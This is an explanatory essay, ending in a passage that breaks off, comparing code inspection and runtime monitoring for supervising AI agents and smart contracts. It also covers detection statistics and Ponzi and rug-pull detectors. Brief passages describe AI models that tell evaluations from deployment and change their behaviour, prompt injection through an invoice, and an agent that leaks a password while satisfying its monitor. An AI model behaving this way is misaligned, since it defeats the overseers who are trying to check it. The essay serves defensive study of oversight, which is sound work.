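# Code inspection and behaviour monitoring as ways to supervise large numbers of autonomous programs

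## What does a supervisor look at when inspecting code, and what when watching behaviour?

An autonomous program is software that acts on the world, for example by paying, trading or sending messages, without a person approving each step. Anyone responsible for large numbers of them, such as a company, an app store or a financial regulator, can look for the bad ones by inspecting the programs themselves or the record of what they do. Inspecting a program means examining its code, its settings and, if it contains a learned model, the numbers inside that model. Antivirus firms, app stores and the people who guard money on public blockchains have used both kinds of evidence for years. Supervisors of AI agents now have to decide how far to rely on each.

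Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a payment agent, one for each business customer. Each copy uses a language model to read invoices, compare them with orders and pay those that are due, some by bank transfer and some through a program on a public blockchain. Ten of the copies send money to the wrong accounts, and the company does not know that any of them do.

A supervisor who inspects code reads files, and can do so before the agent has paid anybody. The files include the source code that programmers wrote or, for the blockchain program, perhaps only the bytecode, which is the compiled form that a machine executes. They also include the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and the prompts, which are standing instructions in ordinary language. The permissions specify which accounts a copy may draw on, up to what amount, and with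 which tools.

A supervisor who watches behaviour works from a record of events. The record includes transactions, with their amounts, recipients and times, as well as the messages the agent exchanges with suppliers. It also includes tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software, such as "look up this order" or "send this payment". Eventually it includes complaints from customers who have lost money, which are hard to ignore but come too late to prevent those losses.

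If all 10,000 copies share the same code and weights, the supervisor needs to read those only once, but each copy produces its own stream of payments. The shared code and weights cannot explain why ten copies differ from the rest. The cause must be something that varies between copies, such as a prompt that one customer edited, a permission that somebody set too wide, a note in a copy's memory, or an invoice with an instruction to the model hidden in its text. The supervisor cannot find that hidden instruction by inspecting files before the invoice arrives.

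### Three methods

Static inspection means judging a program from its code, configuration or weights without running it. The *static code analyzer* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers tools that examine source code or compiled code in this way. Its advantage is that it can cover a wide range of behaviour. NIST's 2019 guide, *Vetting the Security of Mobile Apps*, describes static analysis as an attempt to reason about every behaviour that might arise when the program runs, whatever the input. The attempt cannot always succeed, because no general procedure can determine from the code alone what every program will do. The inspector also needs to be able to read the program. According to the guide, bytecode is relatively easy to turn back into a readable form, but machine code is harder, and even the best tools for it make mistakes.

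*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) discusses an agent similar to the payment agent that issues refunds. An inspector might find that its prompt instructs it to refund returned goods, but none of its tools can show whether the goods came back. Or the inspector might find that the agent can reach the refund step before anything has confirmed that the return arrived. Either finding would mean that the set-up allows a copy to misbehave, even if no copy has done so.

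Sandbox testing means running a program in an artificial environment before release and recording what it does. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a "restricted, controlled execution environment". For the payment agent, this would be a simulated bank and supplier, with test invoices, some of them fraudulent. Choosing the inputs is convenient for the tester, but it is also the method's main weakness, because the program may behave differently on inputs nobody tried. NIST warns that such testing is unlikely to exercise all of a program's code.

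Runtime monitoring means recording and judging what a program does in real use. In an illustration by Barke and Murali, a monitor keeps a running list of the facts a refund agent has established. The agent looks up an order, checks the return policy and then tries to pay a refund of 127. The order's return status is still "not shipped", so the monitor blocks the payment and the agent goes back to ask for confirmation of the return. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) separates runtime verification, in which a monitor observes an execution and analyses the trace it leaves, from runtime enforcement, in which the monitor also controls whether an operation goes ahead, as in the refund example. A company that only reads the previous day's payments may discover a theft, but too late to stop it.

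Supervision methods differ in whether they examine code or behaviour, and in whether they do so before or after release. People often confuse these two distinctions, which makes sandbox testing hard to classify, because the tester observes behaviour before release.

| Evidence | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| What the program is made of | Static inspection of the version on offer | Static inspection again, after an update or a suspicion |
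| What the program does | Sandbox testing | Runtime monitoring |

A study in which sandbox records were better evidence than code therefore supports monitoring in real use only indirectly. Static inspection can continue after release. NIST advises organisations to set rules for re-vetting apps, because an update can require the analyst to treat an app as entirely new software.

The difference between a sandbox and real use matters because some programs behave differently in the two. NIST noted in the same guide that malware increasingly detects emulators, the simulated devices on which testers run it, and changes its behaviour to escape notice. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some AI models can now also tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

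### Smart contracts and AI agents

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. A transaction is a signed request to change that ledger, either by moving money or by calling a program. A smart contract is a program that is stored on the blockchain and runs when a transaction calls it. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide from the blockchain Ethereum, compares it to a vending machine because it produces the same result in the same circumstances and nobody can change its code once it exists. Programmers write the contract in a readable language, and a compiler turns it into bytecode. Ethereum's runtime environment loads this bytecode when it creates the contract, as Packt's *Ushering in the world of Ethereum* explains. The bytecode of every contract is public, even if the programmers keep the source code private. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, refers to financial services,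 such as lending and currency exchange, that smart contracts provide on a public blockchain.

A supervisor of DeFi can thus get both kinds of evidence without asking anyone's permission. This is rare, and it makes DeFi a useful field for comparing the two. But public evidence can still be hard to understand. The *Introduction to smart contracts* warns of "blind signing", in which users approve a transaction without knowing what it will do because the raw data is hard to read.

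An AI agent is an autonomous program in which a language model chooses the actions and carries them out through tools. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a language model in a loop: at each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output is added to the conversation for the next step. Training sets the model's weights, which usually stay fixed after deployment (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). Many agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for the agent to follow. Someone other than the agent's operator often writes these packages.

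Unlike a smart contract, an agent is not a fixed program, even when its weights are fixed. Barke and Murali point out that an agent's "program" is spread across prompts, tools, memories and policies, and that the agent may revise its own memory, plans and instructions while it works. A payment agent that an inspector approved on Monday may be following different instructions by Friday, even though its weights have not changed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between static proofs and runtime monitors. A static proof can cover every possible run of a workflow, but only if someone has defined a finite workflow in advance. Runtime monitors can handle plans the agent makes as it works, because they check each action, or a short run of actions, before it happens.

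The behavioural record also has gaps, which depend largely on who keeps it and which events they choose to log. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent's log records only what the agent reports about itself; the paper's system instead records network traffic and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. For the payment agent, the bank's ledger is independent evidence, but the agent's own note that it "paid the invoice" is not. Barke and Murali imagine an email agent with a rule that it must read a message before answering it. If the monitor records only reading and sending, an agent that reads the message, leaks a password and sends a polite reply has kept the rule.

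### Counting catches and false alarms

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad programs that the supervisor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless programs that the supervisor flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are bad. It is tempting to think that a false positive rate of 1% makes 99% of the flags correct, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of bad programs in the whole population:

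precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the payment company, 10 of the 10,000 copies are bad, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose the supervisor's method has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 bad copies and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Somebody must then examine about 109 copies to find the 9 bad ones, a precision of about 8%, and one bad copy remains undetected. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

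This arithmetic has long been familiar in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson worried partly that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Axelsson acknowledges that the numbers are assumptions, but a detector for any rare event needs a very low false positive rate if most of its alarms are to be genuine.

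The unit of counting also matters and is easy to overlook when comparing studies. Axelsson counted log records, while the example above counts copies. If each payment agent makes 100 payments a day and a monitor judges each payment separately, a 1% false positive rate per payment produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the errors are independent, about 63% of harmless copies will set off at least one alarm each day.

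Many studies summarise a detector by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so the method in the payment example scores only about 0.15. Because F1 depends on precision, it changes with the base rate. Researchers tend to fill their test sets with bad cases to have enough to study, and this can inflate a detector's F1. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) test a detector for AI agents that quietly leave a task unfinished. On test runs of which 87% were failures, it caught 63% of the failures at a false positive rate of 10%, with a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.77. They calculate that with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and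 0.06 if 1% did. In that last case F1 would be about 0.11.

Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their benchmark for this reason and report recall at a fixed limit on false positives. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of monitors for AI agents, uses the formula above to report precision at a chosen base rate. Both methods are better than reporting F1 alone, which is hard for a supervisor to interpret without knowing how many of the test cases were bad.

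### What makes one approach better than another

Someone choosing between inspection and monitoring needs to know what share of the bad programs each method catches, how many false alarms it raises, how long it takes, and how easily the supervised party can defeat it. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a supervisor can always catch more bad programs by flagging more programs.

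Inspection can happen before any harm, but it delays every harmless release while the inspector reads. Monitoring causes no delay at the start, but it needs some behaviour to judge, and a payment may be irreversible minutes after the agent makes it. A monitor can also flag an agent too early. Pramod and colleagues follow an agent that commits at message 25 of its run to sending a password-stealing email, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They credit a monitor only if its first flag falls within that window. A flag at message 1 would disrupt work that was still innocent, and one at message 71 would come after the data had gone.

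The difficulty of evasion is the hardest of the four to measure. An author can disguise code so that an inspector misreads it, a program can behave well for as long as it appears to be in a sandbox, and a thief who knows the monitor's threshold can keep each payment just below it. It matters how much effort each trick takes and whether the program can still do its harm afterwards. Axelsson already listed detectors' resilience to attacks on themselves among the field's open questions. Most published detection rates come from tests on bad programs whose authors were not trying to beat the detector being tested. Pramod and colleagues say their own benchmark probably overestimates real safety, because a real adversary can always come up with something new.

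## What can each approach establish in principle?

Measured detection rates depend on which programs the researchers collected. Some limits on inspection and monitoring hold for any set of programs, because they follow from what programs are. Mathematicians proved the most important of these limits decades before antivirus software existed.

### Why no analyser can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Such questions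 are called undecidable. For example, whether a program can ever pay a thief is undecidable, but whether it is under 500 lines long is decidable because that depends on its text.

A short proof covers the case that matters to a supervisor. Suppose somebody has built a perfect analyser, which reads any program and always answers correctly, in finite time, whether that program can ever pay a thief. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q with two steps:

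1. Run P on x inside a sealed simulation, so that nothing P does reaches the outside world.
2. Pay the thief.

If P stops on x, Q goes on to step 2 and someone loses money, but if P runs forever, Q never gets past step 1 and is harmless. The analyser's verdict on whether Q is harmful would therefore settle whether P stops on x. Since P and x could be anything, a perfect analyser would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such analyser can exist.

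In 1984 Fred Cohen, a graduate student who did much to make computer viruses a subject of research, gave a more direct argument that no virus detector can be perfect. He supposed that a perfect detector existed, and imagined a program that runs the detector on its own code, then does nothing if the verdict is "virus" and infects other files if the verdict is "harmless". The detector is wrong either way. Something similar happens in practice, where malware authors run their files through antivirus products before releasing them and change the files until they pass.

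These proofs rule out only a procedure that is right about every program, but a supervisor just has to judge the programs that people actually submit. A reviewer who noticed step 2 of Q would reject Q without needing to know whether P stops.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that the rules an analyser can enforce exactly, if it must accept or reject each program before the program runs, are the decidable ones. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the analyser can simulate it on every input of that length. "The program eventually stops" is undecidable. The paper's definition of static analysis includes any simulation that is sure to end with a verdict, so the limit applies to sandbox testing too. Even a decidable rule can be impractical to check.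 If each input symbol is a 0 or a 1, checking the 100-step rule this way involves 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30.

### Three ways to live with the theorem

An analyser can avoid the problem by accepting some false alarms. It considers a set of behaviours that includes everything the program can do, and probably some things it cannot. Where it cannot tell whether a condition will hold, it assumes the program might take either branch. If nothing in this larger set breaks the rule, the program cannot break it either. If something does, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false. This method is called over-approximation, and an analyser that uses it is called "sound". Such an analyser misses no violations of the rule, so its recall for that rule is 100%.

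A sound analyser would assume that P might stop, so it would flag Q even if P runs forever. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of an analyser that has to keep out programs that never stop. It could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject every harmless program that needs 101. An analyser that flagged every program would also be sound, but it would be useless.

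The supervisor can also restrict what programmers may write. Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, so every script stops. Ethereum permits loops but charges a fee, called gas, for each step and caps the gas that one transaction can use, so every call to a smart contract also stops. This makes it decidable in principle whether a single call can lose money, although there are far too many possible calls and starting conditions to try them all. The payment company could similarly refuse any program that has unbounded loops or rewrites its own code, but this would also exclude some useful programs.

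A third option is to have the author prove that the program obeys a rule. Finding such a proof can take years, but checking it is mechanical. In proof-carrying code, a scheme George Necula described in 1997, the author sends the proof with the program, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running anything. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a rule that is undecidable from the code alone may be decidable from the code and the proof together. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the recipient rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is harmless.

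### Proofs have become much cheaper

Until recently, hardly anyone could afford such proofs. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that the proofs came to 180 million lines. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to try to crash it. The team automatically converted these tests into formal statements, according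 to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program fail, including inputs the fuzz tests had never tried. A proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

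A program can check a 600,000-line proof, so nobody has to read it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

Comparing the 2026 proofs with seL4 somewhat overstates what most of them establish. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, whereas most of the 2026 proofs establish only that a program will not crash or misuse memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's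 Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for the far more complicated x86 processors common in PCs and servers. It covers a complete run of a program, but assumes one particular processor model and no outside interference.

A program can send money to the wrong account without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work, it rarely fails in the ways that automated tools detect. Even a payment program that has been proven never to crash could steal every payment. Proving that it does not steal requires someone to define what counts as stealing.

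### What people still have to write down

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, identify two things that no proof checker can establish: whether the mathematical model matches the real program, and whether the specification expresses what people want. Their company sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in both being hard, but the figures they cite come from other people's research. When researchers asked leading language models to write formal models of existing software, nearly all the results had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on matching the code. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics were well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

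A proof checker can accept a false claim if the claim is wrongly translated into formal language. In a paper by Cornish and colleagues, the researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The translator wrote the statement formally but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In the same way, the checker would accept a proof that the payment program never pays a thief if the proof assumed an invoice that could never arrive.

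In other AI-assisted projects, people have kept control of the specification. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents built proofs over 1,595 sessions while people controlled the models and specifications. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof scripts for a processor design. For one large task, the researchers checked only about 500 lines of definitions by hand. The agents also found a bug in a specification and proposed the right repair, so the specification work was not entirely human.

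liblzma is a compression library into which an attacker slipped a backdoor in 2024. Memory safety would not have ruled that backdoor out, because a program can let in an intruder without ever misusing memory.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor does not analyse the code, so it has no information about what the program might do later or might have done on other inputs. Schneider proved that it can enforce at most safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite stretch of execution, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it.

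The proof starts from the fact that the monitor sees only one run at a time, so the rule must apply to each run on its own. Because the program might stop at any moment, the monitor cannot allow a bad sequence of steps on the assumption that later steps will correct it. The monitor must also act at some point, so every bad run must become recognisably bad after a finite number of steps.

"Send no message after reading a file" meets these conditions. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program opens a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. Identifying every way the program could send a message is harder, Schneider warns, because some may be buried deep in the system.

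"Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Halting the program before the deadline prevents a violation if the deadline is counted in program steps, but not if it is counted in seconds, because time keeps passing while the program is halted.

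Monitors also cannot exactly enforce information-flow rules, which limit what an observer can infer from a program's behaviour, but the reason is different. Suppose a copy of the payment agent has data showing whether its customer is short of cash, and pays a certain supplier on Monday if so and on Tuesday if not. Every payment is correct and on time, but the supplier can infer the customer's finances from the day of payment. To detect the leak, the monitor would need to compare Monday's payment with what the copy would have done if the customer had not been short of cash, and it cannot observe a run that never happened. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. One example is the ban on sending messages after reading a file, which also blocks many harmless messages.

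Hamlen and colleagues also gave the monitor access to the program's text. Such a monitor can enforce any rule that a static analyser can, because it can run the same analysis when the program loads. It can also enforce some rules that no analyser can enforce exactly, such as "never write to the part of the disk that starts the computer". Deciding from the text whether a program will ever do this is equivalent to the halting problem, but a monitor only has to detect when the program's next step would do it.

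Monitoring is strictly more powerful than static analysis in theory, but Hamlen and colleagues do not conclude that supervisors should always prefer it. A monitor's checks usually slow the program down, which static analysis does not, and a late alarm can leave half-finished work that someone has to undo. The result also assumes that the analyser and the monitor have the same information. If the analyser gets source code and the monitor gets only a compiled version that lacks some of that information, each may be able to enforce rules that the other cannot.

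They also studied program rewriting, in which a tool changes a program before it runs so that the new version is certain to obey the rule. If the original already obeyed, the new version must behave equivalently. Rewriting can enforce some information-flow rules that a monitor cannot. In their example, a directory contains a secret file, and untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare two possible runs of the program, which may differ step by step and still be equivalent overall. A rewriter can replace the command that lists the directory with one that leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file then behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so there is no need to determine which programs are which.

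### A toy program with a hidden trigger

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Here is a small payment program that takes an exchange rate from an outside data feed:

```
pay(supplier, amount):
    rate = read(feed)
    if rate > 2:
        send(amount, account_77)
    else:
        send(amount, supplier)
```

Suppose that account 77 belongs to a thief, and that the rate has stayed between 1 and 1.5 for years.

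A static analyser can find the problem before the first payment. The feed is not part of the code, so a sound analyser assumes the rate could be any number. It reports that money can go to account 77 if the rate exceeds 2, but it cannot predict whether or when that will happen. The report would be the same if account 77 belonged to the customer and the branch were a precaution for holding money back during a currency crisis, so somebody has to find out who owns the account.

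The author can make the program harder to analyse by replacing "rate > 2" with a test of whether a scrambled form of the rate matches a stored value. The analyser would still find the second branch, but perhaps not the rate that triggers it. Fraudulent smart contracts contain disguises of this general kind. A sandbox tester who tried only realistic rates would miss the branch with or without this change.

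Until the rate passes 2, the program may make 3,000 correct payments, and its record will be identical to an honest program's. No monitor that uses only the record can tell the two apart. Once the rate passes 2, the result depends on where the monitor is placed and what rule it has. If it stands between the program and the bank and allows payments only to the supplier in the payment request, it blocks the first bad payment before any money is lost. If it checks the bank's ledger each evening, a whole day's payments may be gone before it detects the theft. A monitor that has no specific rule and looks for unusual patterns may flag the program only after several thefts.

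A rewriter could insert a check in front of each payment:

```
if recipient ≠ supplier: stop
```

The new program pays suppliers normally while the rate is low and stops when the rate passes 2. Nobody has to forecast the rate or work out what triggers the branch, and a program that only ever paid its suppliers would behave as before. But the rewriter has to find every place where the program can send money, including any call to another program that makes payments.

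The check and the monitor apply the same rule, which a person had to think of. Neither would stop a payment on a fraudulent invoice that lists the thief as the supplier.

### Properties of a group

So far each rule has concerned a single program. Suppose each copy of the payment agent may send at most 10,000 a day to any new recipient, and one day ten copies each send 9,500 to the same new account. Each copy's code contains the correct limit, and its record shows that it complied. A supervisor can see the 95,000 total only by combining the ten records.

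To limit total payments, the company needs a monitor that receives all ten streams and can stop any payment that would take the total over the limit. More monitors of the same kind would not help. Schneider showed that monitors working side by side enforce all of their separate rules at once, so ten monitors with a limit of 10,000 each enforce ten separate limits and none on the total. A limit on the total is still a safety property, but it applies to the joint record of all ten streams.

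Even a monitor with the joint record can detect a violation too late to prevent it. In a case that Hamlen and colleagues describe, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. The first program announces that it has finished, the service passes the resource to a second, and then the first program uses it again. By the time the record shows the violation, both programs have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the announcement whether the first program could ever use the resource again, which is as hard as solving the halting problem.

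Programs can also produce group effects that nobody planned. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking very high prices for a textbook about flies. One seller's price was always 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's was about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one eventually passed $23 million. Either formula would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Someone could have predicted the spiral by multiplying the two numbers, but only with access to both formulas.

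Collusion is harder to establish than a runaway price. If two pricing programs both charge 100, they may be keeping the price high together, or they may simply have the same costs. One test is how each would respond if the other cut its price, and in particular whether it would punish the cut. If neither ever cuts its price, even a complete record of both programs' behaviour can't show this, so a supervisor who has only the market's records must wait for a cut. A supervisor who has copies of both programs can run them in a sandbox and cut one price on purpose. Researchers have begun to measure group effects among AI agents in simulated settings.

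## Which identifies fraudulent smart contracts better, their code or their transactions?

Since a smart contract's code and transactions are both public, researchers can train one detector on each and compare the two on the same contracts. In two such experiments, code was the better evidence early on, when few people had lost money. Transactions became equally good evidence of Ponzi schemes after a few dozen payments, but they remained worse evidence of rug pulls, in which the creator of a token drains the money that investors paid for it. Both experiments used old scams, though, and a scammer who knows about the detector may find it easier to rewrite code than to fake a trading history.

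### How a Ponzi contract works

A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Zhang, Wei and Li (2025), in *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts*, divide the contracts that do this into four structural types. Most of the known ones are "chains", which pay investors in the order they joined. A minimal chain might look like this:

```
deposit(investor, amount):
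    add (investor, 2 × amount) to the end of the queue
    while balance ≥ amount owed to the first in the queue:
        pay the first in the queue and remove them
```

If everybody deposits 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), every second deposit triggers a payment of 2 ether to the person at the head of the queue. After 100 deposits, 50 investors have doubled their money and the other 50 can be paid only from new investors' deposits.

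The fraud is visible both in the code, which pays investors only with money from other investors, and in the payments themselves. *Improving the Accuracy of Transaction-Based Ponzi Detection on Ethereum* (Huynh, Dau and colleagues, 2023) plots the history of a real chain contract called DynamicPyramid. Its balance rose through small deposits and fell sharply each time it paid somebody. Nearly all of this happened in the first month, after which the balance could no longer cover the next promised payment. The honest contract used for comparison had regular traffic over a long life and no sharp drops in its balance.

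### How a rug pull works

The creator of a new token usually puts it in a liquidity pool, a contract that holds two currencies and exchanges one for the other. A common design keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the creator starts a pool with 10 ether and 1 million tokens, a product of 10 million. If investors then buy tokens with 10 ether, they receive 500,000, because 20 × 500,000 is also 10 million (ignoring fees). This quadruples the token's price, which may attract more investors.

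Whoever funds a pool receives a claim on its contents. Honest creators often lock or destroy this claim, but a creator who keeps it can withdraw all 20 ether. Alternatively, the token's code may contain a hidden function that creates new tokens. If the creator makes 9.5 million of them and sells them to the pool, the creator receives 19 ether, and the pool is left with 10 million tokens and 1 ether.

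An inspector can find a hidden function in a token's code. But a fraud carried out by withdrawing from the liquidity pool needs no such function, since every pool allows withdrawals.

In *RPHunter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 645 rug pulls by hand. Of the contracts, 203 had code that restricted selling, 189 had code that tampered with balances, and 144 had code that let the owner change things like the tax on trades. Some contracts had more than one of these, and 229 had no obvious code risk. In a token called ZHONGHUA, the code exempted one address from the tax, and the exemption also skipped the check that the sender owned the tokens. The scammer drove the price up 6.5 times, sold 990 billion tokens for 5.884 ether, and left the price at about a four-thousandth of what it had been.

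Rug pull transactions often include wash trading, in which scammers trade with their own accounts to make a token look popular. Transfers also tend to run through a few central accounts. Wu and colleagues found that two measures of this centralization were six times higher for rug pulls than for normal tokens.

### Ponzi schemes: an early lead for code

*Dual-channel Early Warning Framework for Ethereum Ponzi Schemes* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector called Ponzi-Warning, which the researchers tested on 75 Ponzi contracts and 325 normal ones. Its code part counts how often each kind of machine instruction appears in a contract and passes the counts to a small neural network. Its transaction part uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from networks, to analyse the payments between accounts. The researchers tested five designs for this part, each after 10 transactions,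 20, and so on up to 100.

| Evidence | F1 after 10 transactions | F1 after 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Transactions only | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Both | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.93 |

The transaction models first beat the code model between the 30th and the 100th transaction, depending on the design. By then many investors may have paid in.

The choice of contracts favoured detection by transactions. Jin and colleagues had collected 298 Ponzi contracts but excluded 68 that had no transactions and another 155 that had too few for the experiment, which left a quarter of the known cases. A supervisor who had to judge all 298 would have had only the code to examine for the 68 without transactions.

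I would not read much into the exact scores. The test set had 80 contracts, of which about 15 would have been Ponzi schemes, so catching one more or one fewer could shift F1 by almost the whole gap between code alone and the best combination. The paper also calls the 0.89 "accuracy" at one point. If it is accuracy, it is less impressive, because calling every contract normal would be 81% accurate. The finding about timing is more solid, since all five transaction models improved as payments accumulated.

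### Rug pulls: a larger lead for code

RPHunter also has two parts. The code part turns bytecode back into a more readable form, marks suspicious steps using rules for eight kinds of risk, and passes the result to a learned model. The transaction part learns from a network of the token's first 500 transactions. Wu and colleagues tested RPHunter and existing tools on their 645 rug pulls and 1,675 benign tokens. The existing tools included two academic code scanners, Pied-Piper and CRPWarner, which look for fixed patterns.

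| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pied-Piper (code, fixed rules) | 5.8% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| CRPWarner (code, fixed rules) | 56.2% | 47.3% | 40.1% |
| RPHunter, code only | 89.1% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| RPHunter, transactions only | 80.7% | 12.6% | 76.0% |
| RPHunter, both | 93.8% | 1.8% | 94.5% |

How a detector analyses code matters more here than whether it uses code or transactions. CRPWarner flagged 56% of the rug pulls but also 47% of the benign tokens, which is not much better than flagging at random. Pied-Piper looks for only a few kinds of trap, so it raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the rug pulls. The transaction model easily outperformed both scanners, and only a learned model of the code did better.

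Transactions also took longer to become useful. With only the first 100 transactions, the transaction model had an F1 of 64.8%, and adding the code raised it to 91.8%.

### Does the code model detect intent or habits?

Of the 645 rug pulls, 229 had no obvious code risk, yet the code model detected 89% of the full set. Even if it detected all 416 with a visible risk, it must also have detected at least about 160 of the other 229. It is unclear how it could have done so if the means of fraud was not in the code.

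Wu and colleagues suggest that these contracts differ from normal ones in subtle ways that the model learns. One of their experiments supports this, since recall fell only to 81.7% when they removed the marks that the rules put on suspicious steps. So the model seems to get most of its results from the general form of the code, even without marks showing the known kinds of trap.

The most likely explanation is that scammers reuse their own code. Huynh, Cervenjak and colleagues (2024), in *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones*, grouped scammers' addresses by the payments between them and the scams they shared. On Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, the token contracts within a group were on average 74% similar, compared with 27% between groups. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) found that 11,943 scam tokens of another kind, which buyers cannot resell,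 fell into 874 groups of identical code. One group had 1,971 tokens from 1,894 different accounts, so blacklisting accounts would have done little to stop it.

Copied contracts can make a detector look better than it is. RPHunter's training and test sets came from a random split of one collection, so copies of the same contract could end up in both. A model could then label the copies in the test set correctly just by memorising a scammer's template. The benign tokens came from a different dataset than the fraudulent ones, and any consistent difference between the two, such as the age of the contracts, would also help the model tell them apart.

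Something like this may have happened with Ponzi-Warning. Two of the five instructions that most clearly marked a contract as normal were CREATE2 and SAR, which Ethereum added in 2019. Even honest contracts from before then cannot contain them.

Recognising habits is still useful. If most new scams are copies of old ones, a model that recognises copies will catch most new scams. It may miss the first scam by a new author, though, or a scam by an old author who has switched templates.

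A fairer test would train the model on some groups of scammers and test it on others, or train it on older scams and test it on newer ones. In *Catching the Rug*, Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues (2026) split their data by date, arguing that a random split makes results too optimistic because the model can train on data newer than the cases it is tested on. Huynh, Dau and colleagues trained their transaction model without three rarer types of Ponzi scheme, and it then detected about 91% of the contracts of those types. But there were only six such contracts, so this is weak evidence that transactions reveal new types of fraud.

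### RPHunter on new tokens

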